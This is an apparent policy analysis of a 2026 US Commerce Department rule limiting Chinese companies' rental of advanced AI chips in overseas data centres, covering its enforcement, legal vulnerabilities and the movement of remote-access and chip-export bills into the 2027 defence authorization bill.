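If a Chinese start-up rents 250 B200s in Japan, from a data centre with no other Chinese customers, nobody needs to get a licence, because Japan is not one of the five countries and the cluster is below the threshold.

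A cluster just under the limit, with 300 B200s running without interruption, could still do the training computation for Kimi K2 in about four months, on the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for INF Tech. Training a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 on as much text as K2 would take a little over a year. The limit applies to capacity, regardless of the length of the contract.

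The customer could also rent several small clusters from unconnected providers, which might not know about one another. These clusters would not be much use for one large training run, because chips in different clusters could not exchange data quickly enough, but the customer could use them to run separate experiments or answer users' questions. The rule will therefore make it much harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models abroad, but smaller developers could still use foreign clusters, and larger ones could still use them for much of their everyday work.

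### Who wrote the rule, and how people reacted

BIS (2026) announced that the National Security Council (the president's forum for security policy) and the Treasury Department had directed and written the rule. Agencies often consult each other about export controls, but it is strange for one to announce that others wrote its regulation. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

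BIS did not explain the statement. It may have meant to give credit, or to distance itself from a rule that would anger Nvidia and Beijing. BIS still has to run the new system. The rule names two BIS officials as the contacts for questions, and the agency's staff will have to interpret a threshold and definitions that, by the agency's own account, came from elsewhere.

The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the date, but it probably did not produce the policy. BIS had been studying Chinese companies' use of overseas chips since July. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported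 that officials were finishing the rule, and Wiley also describes it as "long-awaited".

In Congress, John Moolenaar welcomed the rule. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes him calling it "an important step" and saying that China had exploited such loopholes for years. He did not mention that rentals inside the United States remain possible.

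In the first reactions outside Congress, Nvidia paused shipments to Southeast Asia, Moonshot's rental in Indonesia was cancelled, China threatened countermeasures and Malaysia partly accepted the rule. Nvidia can also no longer argue that the export rules allow large overseas rentals to Chinese customers "by design".

Cloud providers have until 19 January to comment on the rule, and they have more to say about its details than its principle. They may want BIS to raise the threshold, define linked data centres more narrowly or explain how to prove that a customer is running a recommender system. Large American providers have reason to like parts of the rule, because their local competitors in five countries now need a licence for every advanced chip.

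### Enforcement

BIS can require a foreign data centre to get a licence, but it cannot easily see who is logged in. It will depend on what exporters and data centres report, on tips and intelligence, and on cooperation from governments such as Malaysia's. The agency, already short of resources, must now review chip shipments to five more countries and applications from data centres around the world.

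Megaspeed's case suggests this can be slow, since 17 months passed between the US inspection and the company's addition to the Entity List. Concern about relations with China may explain some of the delay, but BIS will face the same pressure when deciding whether to act against a data centre that serves Alibaba or Tencent.

The rule's main advantage is that BIS does not need to catch every violation. A data centre that wants more Nvidia chips has to convince its supplier, which risks heavy fines if it ignores obvious signs of a Chinese customer. The rule will probably deter listed companies such as Datasection more than a small reseller that plans to close after one deal.

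### Could a court or a later administration remove it?

A company that sued would probably argue that renting out a chip does not change its end use, because the data centre uses the chip to sell computing power both before and after the Chinese customer arrives. BIS also told companies for 17 years that its rules did not cover providing computing power.

The 2018 act gives BIS power over changes in end use, and BIS can reasonably argue that supplying a Shanghai AI developer is a different use from supplying a Japanese bank. Its case is even stronger for new shipments, because a chip sent from the United States to Indonesia is plainly an export, and BIS has long imposed conditions based on what will happen to an item after it arrives.

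A challenger would also have procedural problems. Johnson reports that BIS cited the 2018 act as its authority for issuing the rule without prior notice and comment, and the same act exempts the agency's decisions from most of the usual court review. A data centre owner might hesitate to sue the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips.

Withdrawal is a greater risk to the rule than a lawsuit. BIS put the rule into force in three days without public comment, and a later administration could reverse it just as quickly. It might not need to publish anything in the Federal Register, since BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule with only an announcement.

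The current administration could also suspend the rule as part of a deal with China, as it did in 2025 with its controls on majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Or it could keep the rule and approve most applications. Case-by-case review gives BIS wide discretion, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how BIS was using that discretion. A law giving BIS explicit authority over remote access would make the rule easier to defend in court, but it would not prevent any of this unless Congress also required BIS to use that authority.

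## How the measure reached the 2027 defence bill

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence authorization bill for 2027. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, reportedly includes language on remote access backed by Senator McCormick. The Remote Access Security Act itself had passed the House in January and then stalled in the Senate. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

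### The House vote in January

The House passed H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting. House leaders again used the fast procedure, so the bill needed two-thirds of those voting, or 261 votes. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left and Jim Jordan on the right both voted yes (Congressional Record, 2026).

All 22 members who voted no were Republicans, among them Thomas Massie, Chip Roy and Lauren Boebert. The roll call does not record their reasons, but 20 of the 22 also voted against the next bill that evening, which extended a trade programme for African countries. Many of them may therefore have had broader objections than a dislike of cloud controls.

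Nvidia listed the bill in its lobbying report for that quarter. If industry lobbyists tried to defeat it on the House floor, they had very little success.

### Stuck in the Senate Banking Committee

H.R. 2683 then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where the 2024 version had died. On 20 February the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the committee's senior Republican and Democrat, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, asking them to prioritise the Remote Access Security Act. ARI credited the bill to McCormick and Wyden and said it had passed the House with overwhelming support, but the House had passed Lawler's broader text. Both chambers must pass identical wording before a bill can go to the president, so if the Senate had passed the McCormick–Wyden version, the House would have had to vote again.

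There is no clear public explanation for why the committee did not advance either version. Scott, its chair, may have had doubts. He did not signal support for the related chip bills until December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Lawler's third defence amendment

In June Lawler tried to add the measure to the defence bill, as he had in 2024 and 2025. His text, dated 29 June and published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), used the same definition of remote access that the House had passed in January. A new section made the connection to defence more obvious by requiring the defence secretary to report every year on how the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force uses AI, including how it exploits access to American and allied chips.

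It is unclear what happened to Lawler's amendment. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Accounts of the final package attribute its remote-access language to McCormick and do not mention Lawler's amendment. The simplest explanation is that the Rules Committee left the amendment out, as it did in 2025. The House could also have adopted it, with negotiators later choosing the Senate's wording.

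Like Lawler, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed an amendment to the defence bill. The House Rules Committee published Mast's amendment, which would have added new licence requirements for AI chips.

### Why supporters wanted the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorization bill every year for more than half a century. Most other bills never get a vote in the Senate, where floor time is scarce and a single senator can cause long delays. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) called the defence bill "one of the only vehicles available" for passing policy legislation before the end of that Congress. A measure included in the defence bill does not need its own floor time, and lawmakers who dislike the measure can vote against it only by voting against the whole bill.

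The drawback is that more people can remove the measure before the final vote. The leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees negotiate the final text. If a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, they usually also seek agreement from that committee's leaders, because a dispute over an unrelated measure could delay the bill. For export controls, those committees are Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. Party leaders in both chambers can object too. These are customs more than legal requirements, but they give a committee chair something close to a veto.

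The GAIN AI Act showed that support in one chamber is not enough. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the Senate passed its 2026 defence bill, with that measure included, by 77 to 20. Negotiators dropped the measure two months later. The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it does not show how many senators cared about the chip measure.

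### The three chip bills

On 14 July 2026, news broke that the manager's amendment to the Senate's 2027 defence bill would include three chip bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks' office republished as *Tech* (2026). The descriptions in the table come largely from Faisal, who drew partly on Bloomberg's reporting in December.

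| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on renting |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Reportedly includes McCormick's remote-access language |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Indirect: helps officials find a chip, but not the person logged into it |
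| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and gives allies 150 days to align their own controls | None directly, though it could make rented chips harder for Chinese companies to replace |

The MATCH Act addresses a gap in the export controls on chipmaking machines. China cannot get the most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but it still has older ones that use deep ultraviolet light, according to FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026). Huawei can design capable, if less efficient, chips for production on these older machines.

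Banks announced prematurely in July that he had "secured" the AI OVERWATCH Act's place in the defence bill. Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the Senate bill because they objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that the manager's amendment was still a proposal on 12 November.

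Tech companies opposed all three bills to varying degrees, and the administration had taken no public position by mid-July. Beijing objected quickly. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the plan to put all three in the defence bill a new escalation.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April. It sorts chips into two groups. The "restricted" group includes chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, the ceiling BIS set in January for case-by-case review. BIS would have to refuse every application to sell restricted chips to China. A B200 would be well above the ceiling, and an H200 would be below it.

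The text also restricts any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and scores 4,800 or more. This would prevent Nvidia from designing a new chip for Chinese customers that scores just under 21,000, the way it designed the H800 to fall just under earlier limits.

If Nvidia wanted to sell H200s to a company in China, the April text would have the following effects:

1. Any licence that BIS had already granted for the sale would end.
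2. BIS would reject new applications within one business day until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.
3. BIS would then send each proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in the summer.
4. BIS would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer would not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work.

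Congress would probably need to pass a law to stop a particular licence, and the president could veto that law. The waiting period would still give lawmakers time to object publicly and would make approvals much slower.

Lawmakers changed the bill before July. The news report that Banks's office republished says the version in the manager's amendment shortened the ban on the strongest chips from two years to 18 months. Other details of the April text may also have changed.

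The licence requirement in the April text applies to exporting, re-exporting or transferring a chip to a company that is in China or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It does not cover a Malaysian-owned data centre outside China, even one that plans to rent the chip to Alibaba. A stricter ban on selling Blackwell chips would therefore not stop Chinese companies from renting them, and could make renting more attractive. Congress would need separate language to cover rentals.

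### The Nvidia affair

The chip bills were already candidates for the defence bill before November.

The affair and the resignation are established, but the spying is an allegation, and the suspicion concerns her, not Huang. Lawmakers wanted to know whether the relationship had affected American policy or the movement of chips. John Moolenaar mentioned "possible chip diversion" as a question to investigate, and said Huang's past opposition to export controls now appeared in "a whole new light". Senate majority leader John Thune supported an investigation but warned against assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump.

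Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs and China committees interviewed him on Capitol Hill on 1 December. On 3 December he gave televised testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, where he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

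The Commerce Department also came under pressure. Scott asked Lutnick to testify on 10 December about the department's role. Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's report, reported in a 4 December headline that the Senate had voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skipped a hearing on the 17th.

### Scott's approval on 3 December

Scott gave the last approval that the three bills needed on 3 December, Faisal reports, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

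The bills were in the proposed manager's amendment almost four months before the scandal, so the scandal did not put them on the agenda. But lawmakers and advocates said in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) that the allegations had made the legislation more likely to pass. The scandal probably had more effect at the last stage, when negotiators decide what to keep, which is where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year before. Blocking chip controls that day would have been awkward for Scott because Huang was about to answer questions about China on television.

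Other things had also changed. Huang now told senators that he supported similar legislation, the Commerce Department had issued its own rule on renting, and negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. Scott's reported remarks do not separate the scandal's influence from that of these other changes, so it cannot be measured.

### What the remote-access language could add

Two provisions could explain the reports of remote-access language. One appeared in Banks's July summary of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which WBIW reprinted as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Before approving exports of less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that they would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties". This requirement resembles a condition that BIS set in January for H200 sales. The provision covers chips sold to China, so it would not affect chips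 rented in Malaysia.

The second is language that Faisal attributes to McCormick, which targets Chinese AI companies that remotely use advanced chips in overseas data centres. That sounds more like McCormick's own bill, S. 3519. It would also be his second attempt to put the idea in a defence bill, after the amendment he offered with Wyden in 2025. But the two descriptions could refer to the same clause, and negotiators could have rewritten either text.

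Judging by the early summaries, McCormick's language may have been a late addition to the bill, or a part that few people thought worth mentioning. In the July ARI statement *Senate NDAA takes major step to strengthen AI chip export controls*, Rocco described the combined effect of the three bills as restricting chips, detecting smuggling and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. He did not include renting. Mollenkamp's November account of the chip provisions mentioned chip security and an export ban.

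Its value depends on the wording, because BIS had already restricted large overseas rentals in November. The table compares three possibilities.

| What the final text might do | Chips rented in Malaysia | Chips rented in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Give BIS the power in S. 3519 to license remote access | A firmer legal basis for the November rule, and power to cover smaller rentals | New power to require a licence |
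| Cover only overseas data centres | A firmer legal basis for the November rule | No change |
| Require only the certification in Banks's July summary | No change | No change |

The first possibility would add the most. S. 3519 defines remote access by the customer rather than by a shipment, so BIS could apply the definition to chips that never leave the United States. It could also regulate a rental directly, without arguing that the data centre had changed the chip's end use. If the language covers only overseas data centres, as Faisal's description suggests, rentals inside the United States would remain the largest gap.

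S. 3519 only allows controls, whereas the April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act repeatedly says that BIS "shall" require or deny licences. If McCormick's language is also mandatory, a future administration would find cloud controls much harder to drop.

One part of the April text could instead widen the cloud loophole. It would exempt "trusted" American companies from several chip licence requirements when they send chips to countries such as Malaysia and keep ownership and control of them. A cloud provider still owns the chips it rents out, so renting them to Chinese customers might not break those conditions. If the exemption stays in the final text, Congress or BIS would need to make clear that trusted companies still need permission to serve large Chinese customers.

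### What still has to happen

The table shows where the defence bill stood on 4 December.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The House passes its own version | Done in July, 216–212 |
| Congressional leaders accept the three chip bills | Done |
| The Senate Banking chair agrees | Done on 3 December |
| Negotiators release the final text | Expected within days, according to Bloomberg |
| The House and Senate pass the same text | Not yet |
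| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | Not yet |

Negotiators could still change the chip provisions before releasing the text. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the three measures would pass. That estimate is not specific to the AI OVERWATCH Act or its remote-access language.

Trump's position is the other large uncertainty. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued in the same story that Trump would have to sign the defence bill almost regardless of what it contained, because he wants higher military spending and money for the Iran war. West is probably right about Trump's incentives, but Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for internet companies, and Congress overrode him. Banks has tried to make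 a veto less likely by presenting his bill as a way to put Trump's chip policy into law. That argument fits the ban on Blackwell sales better than the 30-day review, which would give Congress a role in decisions the administration now makes alone.

H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. If the defence bill passes without McCormick's language, supporters of a remote-access law will have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress. The November rule would stay in force in the meantime unless the administration withdrew it.
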